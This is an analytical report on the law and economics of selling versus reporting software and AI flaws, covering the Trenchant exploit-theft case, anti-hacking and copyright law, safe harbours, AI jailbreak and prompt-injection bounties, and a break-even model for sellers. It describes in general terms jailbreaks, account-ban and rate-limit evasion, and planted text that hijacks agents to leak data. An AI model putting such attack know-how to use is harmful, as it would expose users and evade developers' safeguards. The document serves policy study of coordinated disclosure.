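Export controls apply when an exploit or the knowledge behind it crosses a border. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software" to their control list. Researchers complained that they might need a licence to send a bug report to a foreign vendor, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure. The United States introduced its own version in 2022. A researcher may therefore be able to send technical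 details abroad in a bug report without a licence, but need one to sell the same details to a foreign broker.

Sanctions prohibit almost all dealings with the people and companies on a government's list, whatever the product. The US Treasury can impose civil penalties even on someone who did not know that the other party was on the list. This puts sellers at risk when they use a broker who hides the customer's identity.

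### The case of Peter Williams

Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining the business that became Trenchant, an exploit developer owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant sells its exploits to the United States and its closest intelligence partners. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Williams stole at least eight exploit components from Trenchant's secure network between April 2022 and August 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker, which the Treasury later identified as Operation Zero.

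Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes court records showing that Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each exploit. The first was for about $240,000. One from December 2023 promised $2 million, in line with a bounty the broker had advertised that September. The last, from June 2025, promised $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000. Williams also agreed to keep exploits working after the sale, in one case for $10,000 a month.

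Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million in all, and one of them used a price that Operation Zero had advertised. Prosecutors say he received $1.3 million, about a third of the maximum. Zero Day points out that the court records describe this as upfront payments, so he may have received more.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. The company put Williams, who had just become general manager, in charge of the inquiry. He kept selling exploits, including at least one after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. He signed his last contract days before an interview with the FBI.

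Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, each with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to the Department of Justice. Prosecutors sought $35 million in restitution, based on the value Williams had given the FBI for two of the eight tools. The court set restitution at $11.3 million, Zero Day reported, which is almost nine times what he is known to have received.

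His lawyer argued that the exploits were commercial products, not classified ones, and that prosecutors could not show he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to the Russian government. Those arguments might reduce a sentence, but they don't rebut the charge, because the exploits belonged to Trenchant and selling them even to a harmless buyer would have been theft.

On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on the buyer. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, named Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies, including the newer broker Advance Security Solutions. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The sanctions froze any property the seven had in the United States and barred Americans from nearly all dealings with them.

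The Treasury also said that Zelenyuk had tried to develop ways to extract personal and other sensitive data that people upload to AI applications such as large language models. It did not say that he succeeded, or that he bought a method from anyone. Still, this is better evidence that an exploit broker is interested in AI flaws than anything in the published price lists.

The State Department separately penalised Zelenyuk, Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates in the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the Act covers foreigners who knowingly benefit from a serious theft of trade secrets, as well as the thief. The law firm advises companies that buy technology to check that it isn't stolen.

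The sanctions now prohibit Americans from selling Operation Zero even flaws they found themselves. Before February 2026, such a sale would not have been the crime Williams committed, though it might have required an export licence.

### Anti-hacking law and the good-faith policy

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, bans getting information from a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Violations are crimes, and some victims can also sue. A researcher who takes apart a photo program or studies a downloaded open-weight model on her own computer faces little risk under the CFAA. Testing a website or most leading AI models carries more risk because it means using somebody else's computer.

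The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant had taken money to look up a person in a police database. The court held that he had not broken the law, because he had permission to use the database, even though he misused the information.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research. Under the department's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the information primarily to make that kind of product or service, or its users, safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. Violating a website's terms of service does not by itself justify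 a federal charge.

A researcher who sells a flaw to a broker would probably fail the third part of the definition, since the broker's customers need the flaw to stay unpatched. A researcher who reports it for a bug bounty should pass. The policy therefore gives researchers a legal reason to prefer reporting, at least when they had to access someone else's computer to find the flaw.

The policy protects researchers less than it seems to, however. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security (2022) that a defendant cannot get a case dismissed by pointing to the policy. He also thought the line between legitimate research and other hacking was still unclear, and he couldn't think of a past case that the policy would have changed. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022), from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, added that companies could still sue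 researchers and that some state anti-hacking laws were even broader than the federal one.

Researchers seem to worry most about lawsuits. Brian Krebs, who writes Krebs on Security, often hears from people who want advice before reporting a flaw, and most of them fear the company more than the government. Often they have gone a little too far. For instance, a researcher finds that a website returns any customer's record and downloads the whole database, when a few records would have proved the flaw. Others worry that their automated tests slowed down the service and that the company has already logged them as an attack.

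The phrase "security flaw" is hard to apply to AI research. A tester who tricks an email assistant into revealing another user's messages has found a security flaw, though she should use her own accounts for the test. If another tester shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, she has found an AI flaw that may not be a security flaw. This second tester may not need the policy, because asking questions through an ordinary account looks like authorised use. But if a prosecutor or company disagreed, she would have a weaker claim to its protection than the first tester.

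### The copyright exemption that AI researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants exemptions. Good-faith security research has one, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) received no objections to renewing it.

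In the same round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for people who bypass generative AI models' safeguards to study bias. The bug-bounty platform HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, wanted to extend it to research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copied works. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Some app developers and copyright owners opposed the petition.

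The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, agreed that the research was important but recommended refusing the exemption. She reasoned in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the researchers were using models on companies' own platforms, so the companies' terms of service and their enforcement restricted them, not section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not stop a company from closing an account. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), an official explained that the decision was not a judgement on the research and that Congress or another agency might want to act.

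The grounds for that loss partly helped researchers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists three common techniques that, on the Copyright Office's reading, do not by themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast a user can send requests. The Center's Hacking Policy Council had asked for that clarification, so it had some reason to present the result as a success. The Center also acknowledges that a researcher who breaks encryption to study bias may still violate section 1201, and that none of this protects anyone from the CFAA or from a claim for breach of contract. The Copyright Office's reasoning depends on what the technique does, not on the motive, so it presumably helps someone who sells jailbreaks as much as someone who reports them.

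### Terms of service and safe harbours

A developer can punish a tester without going to court by closing her account, which may end an experiment halfway through or prevent her from checking whether a fix works. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point to common terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A company could read these terms broadly enough to cover most serious testing, since measuring how often a model fails usually requires thousands of automated requests.

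In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over research done in good faith within set rules. The legal part of the proposal protects people from being sued by the developer if they follow its disclosure policy and avoid harm. To address bans, the technical part suggests that developers let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers an independently reviewed appeal. The group did not want companies to be the only judges of good faith, because a company has an interest in finding that an embarrassing study broke the rules.

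Several developers already had a legal safe harbour, but it mainly covered conventional security research. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies on its platform can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing of their own systems as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service. The promise doesn't cover other companies' systems.

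Legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from lawsuits, have spread further than technical ones, which protect them from account suspension, probably because legal ones are easier for developers to offer. Developers seldom sue researchers, but their systems frequently suspend accounts, often automatically. To exempt researchers from suspension, a developer has to decide in advance who counts as one. Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a researcher could still face prosecution, or legal action from another company whose servers they accessed during the work.

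### Do legal threats keep researchers quiet?

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a survey of security researchers in 2016. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) reports that 60% of them gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor on disclosure, yet 92% used some form of coordinated disclosure. Fear of legal action was evidently widespread, but it had not stopped most of these researchers from reporting. The survey could easily have missed people who had given up on research or never talked about their findings, and it came before the 2022 policy and today's AI models.

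Researchers who lose trust in a vendor may also go public. In May 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unpatched Windows vulnerabilities with working exploit code. The researcher said that Microsoft had received the reports first and then deleted the account used to submit them. Microsoft said the researcher had not properly coordinated the disclosure, accused them of enabling crime, and mentioned its Digital Crimes Unit and possible action by law enforcement. Other researchers responded with their own complaints about reporting to Microsoft. The company later said it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, but kept the right to involve the police when someone breaks the law and harms customers.

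In 2020, researchers at MIT found flaws in Voatz, a voting app used in several American elections. Voatz denied the findings and withdrew its legal protections for independent researchers. According to some of those involved, it also reported one researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then removed the company from its platform. The dispute might reasonably have deterred other researchers from studying voting apps, but nobody can count how many studies were never started because of it.

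The evidence for AI is even thinner. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on a letter calling for protection showed a "high likelihood of chilling effect". Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, writes that people who find AI flaws often stay silent or disclose them informally. Neither gives a count, and Bugcrowd sells reporting services. None of these sources names an AI developer that sued someone for good-faith testing. Researchers are more likely to lose their accounts, which matters most to independent researchers who have no contact inside the company to get them restored.

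Legal threats probably silence some honest researchers, but bad communication may do as much damage. In the 2016 survey, 70% of respondents expected regular updates from the vendor, while most did not expect money. Those who went public often did so after the vendor stopped answering.

### Why vendors keep limits

Vendors have reasons to refuse a blanket promise. A researcher and a terrorist trying to get nerve agent instructions out of a chatbot send much the same messages. If claiming to do research were enough to keep an account open, malicious users would claim it too. Even Weiss, who asked for the copyright exemption, wanted measures to prevent its misuse. Vendors also have duties to their other customers and cannot give a stranger permission to read those customers' data.

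These are good arguments for setting rules, such as using test accounts and stopping once the flaw is proven, but weaker ones for leaving the rules vague or letting the company alone decide who broke them. The case for limits is stronger for account bans than for lawsuits, because a developer may have to suspend an account within minutes, before it knows who is behind it, but has time to find out before it sues.

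### Europe's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report vulnerabilities in their products once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting them. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning about the exploitation, then a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

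The Act does not impose this duty on researchers or protect them from lawsuits. A flaw found in good-faith testing does not trigger the deadlines if no attacker has used it. If attacks have begun, a researcher's report may trigger the 24-hour deadline, and the vendor can no longer keep the problem to itself. Before the Act passed, dozens of security experts objected that it would give governments lists of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments' own agencies could use. The final text allows authorities to delay passing on a report in exceptional cases.

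The duty covers AI applications that people install on their phones, and the remote services those applications need to work, because both are products under the Act. It probably does not cover a chatbot that people reach only through a website. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as an exploited vulnerability if it produces forbidden text but compromises no device or data.

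## When does selling pay more than reporting?

Selling a flaw pays more than reporting it when the price more than makes up for the bounty and credit the seller gives up, the chance that the buyer never pays, and the risk of punishment. Nobody has measured most of these for AI flaws, but developers publish their bounties, so we can estimate how large an offer would have to be.

### What developers pay for security flaws

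AI developers that pay for jailbreaks usually have a separate programme for security flaws. The security programmes resemble those of any software company. If a researcher finds that she can open other customers' conversations, engineers can reproduce the problem, fix the code, and check that the fix works.

OpenAI has raised its security bounties twice since the start of 2025. The first increase lifted the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The second came in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring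 the total to $172,000.

The headline figure overstates the change at the top, since the highest base reward is still $100,000. The rest of that figure comes from bonuses, including a multiplier for high-quality reports and a loyalty bonus that rises over five tiers, so a first-time reporter probably can't reach the maximum. People who find ordinary flaws gained more. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days, so nobody lost money by reporting just before the announcement.

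Under Anthropic's security policy of May 2026, which covers the company's infrastructure and code, a valid report can earn little or nothing. If two people report the same flaw, only the first is paid. Several flaws with one underlying cause earn one bounty. A report that leads the company only to add a warning to its documentation earns $100, at the company's discretion.

Google opened a programme for AI flaws in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, or $30,000 for an unusually original report. It pays for flaws that let an attacker use a Google assistant against its user, for example to unlock the user's front door, but not for jailbreaks. Microsoft offered $250 to $30,000 that year for flaws in its Copilot assistants.

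Two independent programmes cover some of what the developers leave out. The security firm Protect AI relaunched huntr in 2023 to pay for flaws in open-source machine-learning software, whose maintainers seldom have money for bounties. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, started 0din in 2024 and offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks and similar flaws in other companies' models.

### What they pay for jailbreaks

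Developers were slow to pay for jailbreaks. On its Bugcrowd page in 2024, OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model are not individual bugs that can be fixed directly, and that solving them often takes substantial research. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that many bounty programmes specifically excluded jailbreaks. He added that people broadly recognised that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent. A company that paid for each example would therefore spend a lot to confirm that its model had this weakness.

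Anthropic avoided this problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as those that could get answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* was offering up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that revealed detailed information about biological threats. Accepted participants get free access to a model for testing. Anthropic scores the answers for detail and accuracy, and it alone decides how much to pay for each jailbreak.

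OpenAI's equivalent, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 in April to the first person whose prompt got the model to answer all five biological safety questions from a fresh conversation without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Both companies choose participants from applications and make them sign an NDA.

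Prompt injection falls between the two kinds of programme. In March 2026, OpenAI started a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful flaws that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks but covers, for instance, planted text that takes over a victim's AI agent and leaks the victim's data, provided the attack works at least half the time. Quinn, of the news site Digit, put the top reward at $7,500.

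| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | November 2026 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks, biological threats | $35,000 | May 2026 |
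| Google, AI products | Attacks that turn an assistant against its user | $20,000, or $30,000 with a bonus | October 2025 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws in its AI assistants | $30,000 | 2025 |
| 0din | Jailbreaks and related flaws in others' models | $15,000 | 2024 |

The programme that covers hijacked agents has the lowest maximum in the table, even though the AI flaw most useful to a spy agency is probably one that lets it hijack an email assistant. OpenAI can move a report from its safety programme to its security programme, so a serious hijack might earn much more than $7,500, but a researcher can't count on that when deciding whether to report it.

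### Anthropic's $520 an hour

According to its May 2025 report on safeguards, Anthropic paid bounties of $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks, with more for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. To explain these amounts, the company reasoned that if a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, the top bounty comes to $520 an hour. That is about five times the hourly pay Ablon and Bogart assumed for people who write software exploits.

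The 50 hours is the average for the four people who got all eight answers in the public challenge described earlier, which ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total on the challenge, and that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days.

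Only one of the four had a jailbreak that Anthropic considered clearly universal. Another was borderline, because its finder had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question. The other two did not meet the contest's definition. The 50-hour average is therefore mostly based on people who got the model to answer every question without finding a clearly universal jailbreak, which is what the bounty pays for.

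The $520 figure also leaves out everyone who failed. The four winners spent about 200 of the 3,700 hours. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, or about $15 an hour across all participants. Even if all four had received the top bounty of $26,000, the average would have been only $28 an hour. In an earlier test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and none of them found one.

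These averages understate what an expert could earn. Many of the 339 people who passed the first question were probably just curious, and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until the third day. A specialist who spent 50 hours on each attempt and succeeded in one out of five would make $104 an hour at the top rate, about the same as Ablon and Bogart's exploit developer. At the bottom rate of $1,500, even a specialist who succeeded every time would make $30 an hour.

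The number of hours could also be quite different for a deployed model. The challenge was easier than a real attack because a grader checked the answers, while a weapon builder can check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it would normally have watched for attacks and responded. But the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so it warned that they might be easier to defeat.

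An hourly rate can help someone decide whether to start looking for a jailbreak. Once she has found one, she has already spent the 50 hours, so the choice between selling and reporting depends on what she would get from each.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose she cares only about money and puts a money value on public credit. Selling then pays more than reporting when

pS − qL > aB + C

The left side is her expected payoff from selling, and the right side is her expected payoff from reporting. The values below are illustrative assumptions, except for the bounty, which comes from Anthropic's 2025 programme.

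| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| S | Sale price | To be found |
| p | Chance that the buyer pays | 0.5 |
| q | Chance that the seller is caught and punished | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if caught, including fines, lost earnings and prison | $1 million |
| a | Chance that the developer accepts the report | 0.6 |
| B | Bounty | $26,000 |
| C | Value of public credit | $20,000 |

The report is worth 0.6 × $26,000 = $15,600 in expected bounty plus $20,000 in credit, or $35,600. A sale costs her 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 in expected punishment. The expected payment therefore has to exceed $85,600, and since she has only an even chance of being paid, the price has to exceed $171,200. Changing the assumptions one or two at a time gives these results:

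| Change | Break-even price |
|---|---|
| None | $171,200 |
| Secrecy makes public credit worthless | $131,200 |
| No public credit and no risk of punishment | $31,200 |
| Bounty of $50,000, as OpenAI now offers | $200,000 |
| Chance of being caught rises to 10% | $271,200 |
| Chance of being paid falls to 25% | $342,400 |

Punishment matters most in the starting case, accounting for $100,000 of the $171,200 break-even price, against $40,000 for credit and about $31,000 for the bounty. If Anthropic paid its minimum bounty of $1,500 instead of its maximum, the break-even price would fall only to $141,800. But without credit and punishment, only the bounty would deter her from selling, and the same cut would lower the price from $31,200 to $1,800. So bounties have the most influence on people who can sell safely and would get no public credit for reporting.

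The risk of punishment also varies widely between sellers. An American who sells her own discovery to an American agency may face almost none, as the last section explained. With q at zero and the other values unchanged, her break-even price is $71,200. Someone who steals exploits from an employer faces a much higher risk. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, is known to have received $1.3 million, and the court ordered restitution and forfeiture of at least $12.6 million. Even ignoring his sentence of more than seven years in prison, his sales were a good bet only if his chance of being caught was below about one in ten.

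For most people who find a jailbreak, though, the chance of being paid may matter more. The even chance in the example applies to someone who has a buyer. A student who has just got past a chatbot's safeguards probably doesn't know one, and nobody has documented a sale of this kind. If her chance of finding a buyer and being paid is 5%, the break-even price is about $1.7 million, so in practice she has nothing to gain by trying to sell.

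### How an NDA changes the sums

The two largest jailbreak bounties come with an NDA. Anthropic lets participants say that they were selected for its programme, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it, so they may never be able to publish it. The NDA in OpenAI's April terms covered every prompt, answer and finding. Anthropic's security programme, which covers bugs in its servers, is more liberal. It supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to agree the timing with the company first.

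Developers have a decent reason to demand NDAs, since a published jailbreak might work on another company's model. But if researchers value credit, the developer has to pay more for secrecy. Under the assumed numbers, a researcher who signs an NDA loses $20,000 of credit and has a 60% chance of getting the bounty, so the developer would have to raise the bounty by about $33,000 to compensate her. When OpenAI doubled its reward, it added $25,000, which at the same odds is worth $15,000 in expectation, less than the lost credit.

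An NDA may push researchers towards publishing more than towards selling. In the example, a report under an NDA is worth $15,600, while posting the jailbreak online brings credit worth $20,000 and doesn't require finding a buyer. At Anthropic's current maximum of $35,000, reporting is worth slightly more than posting, at $21,000. The credit figure is invented, so the exact bounty at which reporting becomes the better option means little, but the effect of an NDA may help explain why so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Anthropic seems to expect some to appear there, since it also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks that people have found on public sites.

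### What the model leaves out

The model treats a 5% chance of losing $1 million as a cost of $50,000. Most people don't have $1 million and would pay much more than $50,000 to avoid that risk, so a cautious person's break-even price is higher than the table shows. An overconfident seller may think she will never be caught, which lowers her break-even price.

The bounty is also uncertain. She has to hand over the flaw before she learns what the developer will pay, which is the reverse of the problem Miller had with his buyers. Someone else may report the flaw first, and this will happen more often as more people look for jailbreaks. Some software projects have suspended their bounties because AI tools flood them with reports.

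Some people can't collect a bounty. Anthropic's security policy excludes people on sanctions lists and residents of any country that the US government has sanctioned. If someone in such a country doesn't fear American prosecutors or want public credit, selling at any price pays more than reporting, and a higher bounty wouldn't change that.

Finally, the model leaves out conscience. A researcher who thinks a buyer might hurt people could refuse to sell at any price, and many say they would. The next section discusses this.

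### Does a bounty have to match the market price?

Developers may not lose a flaw just because a broker or criminal would pay more for it, even though a $50,000 bounty looks small next to the millions brokers advertise. Researchers also can't easily ask developers to match a higher offer. Anthropic's security policy forbids making payment a condition of disclosure, so someone who asked the company to match a broker's offer would break the rules and could lose its promise not to sue.

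The usual reply is that a bounty only has to beat what the seller can expect from a sale after allowing for the risks. Suppose a buyer offers $250,000 for the jailbreak in the example. The sale is worth $125,000 after allowing for the chance of not being paid, and $75,000 after also allowing for punishment. Public credit for reporting is worth $20,000, so the bounty has to be worth an expected $55,000. Since the developer accepts only 60% of reports, it has to offer about $92,000. This is well above current jailbreak bounties but little more than a third of the market price. If the buyer offers only $100,000, reporting pays more even without a bounty.

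Selling also takes more work than reporting, which a comparison of prices leaves out. A broker wants an exploit that works every time and may expect the seller to keep it working after the vendor changes the product. A bounty programme usually needs only enough proof to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI's new multiplier pays extra for a reliable demonstration, but the researcher can still stop there.

The reply is convincing for illegal and unreliable buyers, but it fails when the sale is safe. If a government agency makes the same $250,000 offer, is 90% likely to pay, and the seller risks no punishment, the sale is worth $225,000. To compete, a developer that accepts 60% of reports would have to offer about $342,000, which is more than the market price. When punishment and credit are both negligible, the bounty has to exceed the market price whenever the buyer is more likely to pay than the developer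 is.

So a developer can sometimes compete by becoming a more dependable buyer. If it accepted 90% of valid reports instead of 60%, the bounty needed to compete with the government agency would fall from $342,000 to $228,000. It could move toward that rate by publishing its grading rubric, paying researchers who independently found the same flaw, and telling researchers early what a report is worth. These changes would also cost money, because the developer would pay more often, but the money would go to people who had done the work.

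Even then, outbidding governments may be a poor use of money. A developer that wants to keep jailbreaks off the market has to buy all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works. If a model has a hundred universal jailbreaks, buying them all would cost $5 million at $50,000 each, or about $34 million at $342,000 each. A government could also raise its offer. Paying a high price makes more sense if jailbreaks are rare, or if a fix for one blocks many others, as Anthropic's retrained classifiers did in its test.

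Very high bounties can also give employees who know where a product is weak a reason to resign and report the flaws as outsiders, or to pass them to a friend. Most of the people a bounty attracts would never have sold a flaw. They might have ignored it, posted it for fun, or spent the week on another company's product. A prompt reply and a few thousand dollars may be enough to make reporting worth their time.

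## Why do researchers who could sell say they do not?

Some researchers refuse to sell flaws because they expect the buyer to hurt people. Others would lose a paper or a job offer that is worth more to them than the price. Many say they enjoy breaking things, which has little to do with selling. The break-even model in the last section left out conscience and used an invented value for public credit, so we can't use it to measure how much these reasons matter. Researchers' own accounts help, as long as we check whether a reason would stop someone from selling or only explains why they look for flaws.

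### Carlini's puzzles

Nicholas Carlini has co-authored papers that break more defences against adversarial examples in image classifiers than everyone else's papers combined. He confirmed this, with some caveats, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, and said it was mainly because he enjoys the work and gets to it before other people do. In *Why I attack*, Carlini writes that he attacks defences because he likes solving puzzles, not out of a fundamental desire to do good. He also thinks the work is important, because nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken.

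In Metacast's podcast interview *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), Carlini explained how these motives fit together. He tries to maximise how good he is at something multiplied by how much it matters, and he considers only work that leaves the world better off. Medicine might matter more than attacking models, but he would dislike it and do it badly. A job twice as important would be a worse choice if he did it only a quarter as well.

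The interviewer asked Carlini whether he had ever decided not to pursue a vulnerability for ethical reasons, and he couldn't think of a case. He said research ideas mostly come from deliberate effort, so he finds it easy not to think about the "morally fraught" ones. He has little respect for people whose work makes the world worse, since they could always do nothing instead.

Enjoyment can't explain why someone reports a flaw instead of selling it, because a seller gets to solve the same puzzle. Charlie Miller listed "It's fun" first among his reasons for breaking systems in *Breaking Security Systems* (Miller, 2008), a conference talk he gave after selling his Linux exploit to a US agency. Carlini's rule against harmful work is more relevant. He doesn't discuss selling in his essay, so we can only infer how he would apply it. The rule would be hard to reconcile with selling to a broker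 who won't name the customer, but it might allow a sale to a police force he trusted.

Carlini also said, in Latent Space's *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, that he wants the best known attack to be public so that people can at least defend against it. Otherwise, someone else might find it, keep it secret for a couple of months, and then use it on everything. He had some evidence for this worry. A week after his team published a way to extract part of a commercial language model through its public interface, another researcher independently published the same attack.

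Before the attack, his team also got OpenAI's written permission to extract part of its models, on the condition that they delete the result. Google's lawyers, who had to approve the project, accepted this arrangement.

Carlini could easily refuse buyers, if any ever approached him, because he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind and publishing attacks was a large part of his job. His example shows that someone can build a successful career on breaking AI systems without selling exploits, but we can't infer from it what a student with no salary would do if offered $100,000.

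### What bug hunters say they want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked a wider group what they get from reporting flaws for bounties. In 2019, 56 hunters listed the benefits and problems in their own words. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated how much each item mattered. The researchers also interviewed 24 people from the two groups.

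They estimated a "worth" for each of ten benefits from the ratings, and the ten worths add up to about one. The chance that a hunter rates one benefit above another is its worth divided by the sum of the two. A hunter would rate money above altruism about three times in four, since 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.062) is 0.75.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Worth |
|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 |
| Learning | 0.170 |
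| Enjoyment | 0.140 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 |
| Community | 0.071 |
| Altruism | 0.062 |
| Reputation | 0.048 |
| Merchandise and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 |

Altruism's eighth place in the survey doesn't show how many hunters would sell to anyone who paid enough, because the survey was about the benefits of bug bounties. A hunter who would never sell to a spyware company has no reason to list that as a benefit. Eight of the 24 interviewees said that something mattered more to them than money. One reported flaws whether or not anyone paid, because he wanted to make companies secure.

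The survey mostly reached people who report vulnerabilities. The researchers sent direct messages to 586 hunters with public reports on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, and they think most of the 159 responses came from those messages. Someone who sells only to brokers wouldn't have been on that list, and a hunter who both reports and sells has good reasons not to mention the sales.

Some researchers both report flaws and sell exploits. Vitaliy Toropov, who sold Flash exploits to Hacking Team, had reported dozens of bugs since 2011 to two programmes that buy flaws and pass them on to vendors. Tsyrklevich noticed that these reports dropped steeply towards the end of 2013, about when Toropov first approached Hacking Team. A survey a year earlier would have counted him as someone who reports flaws.

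GNUCITIZEN's *Exploit Sweatshop* is franker than most people would be in a survey. Its writer thought he would quite probably sell an exploit to a legitimate company for $5,000 within ten months. He added that a "dodgy" buyer might pay six times as much, and that the risk was all he had to worry about. He did not mention victims, and his reasoning matches the break-even model almost exactly.

For *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* (2026), Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write exploits. One admitted that he used to sell his. He said that he had since grown and now considered reporting flaws publicly, which might even lead to a job at a company like Facebook. He gave both a moral reason and a career reason, and it is hard to know which one changed his behaviour. He had also once found a flaw in Facebook's chat and used it for about two months, until Facebook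 fixed it.

The 16 participants were volunteers, found mainly through professional contacts, and we can't estimate how common selling is from the one former seller among them. But his account shows that people can move from selling to reporting, as well as the reverse.

### What a sale costs a career

Public credit for reporting a flaw can help a researcher win work from employers and clients. In 2007 Microsoft had no plans to pay for flaws, according to Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007). It said that many researchers were happy to report in return for credit, which they could put on a résumé. Schneier (2012), in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, argued that coordinated disclosure lasted because of this kind of reward. He wrote that finders had once gained little except notoriety, which they could get by publishing a flaw immediately.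 Later they could get lucrative consulting work, and a reputation for behaving responsibly helped.

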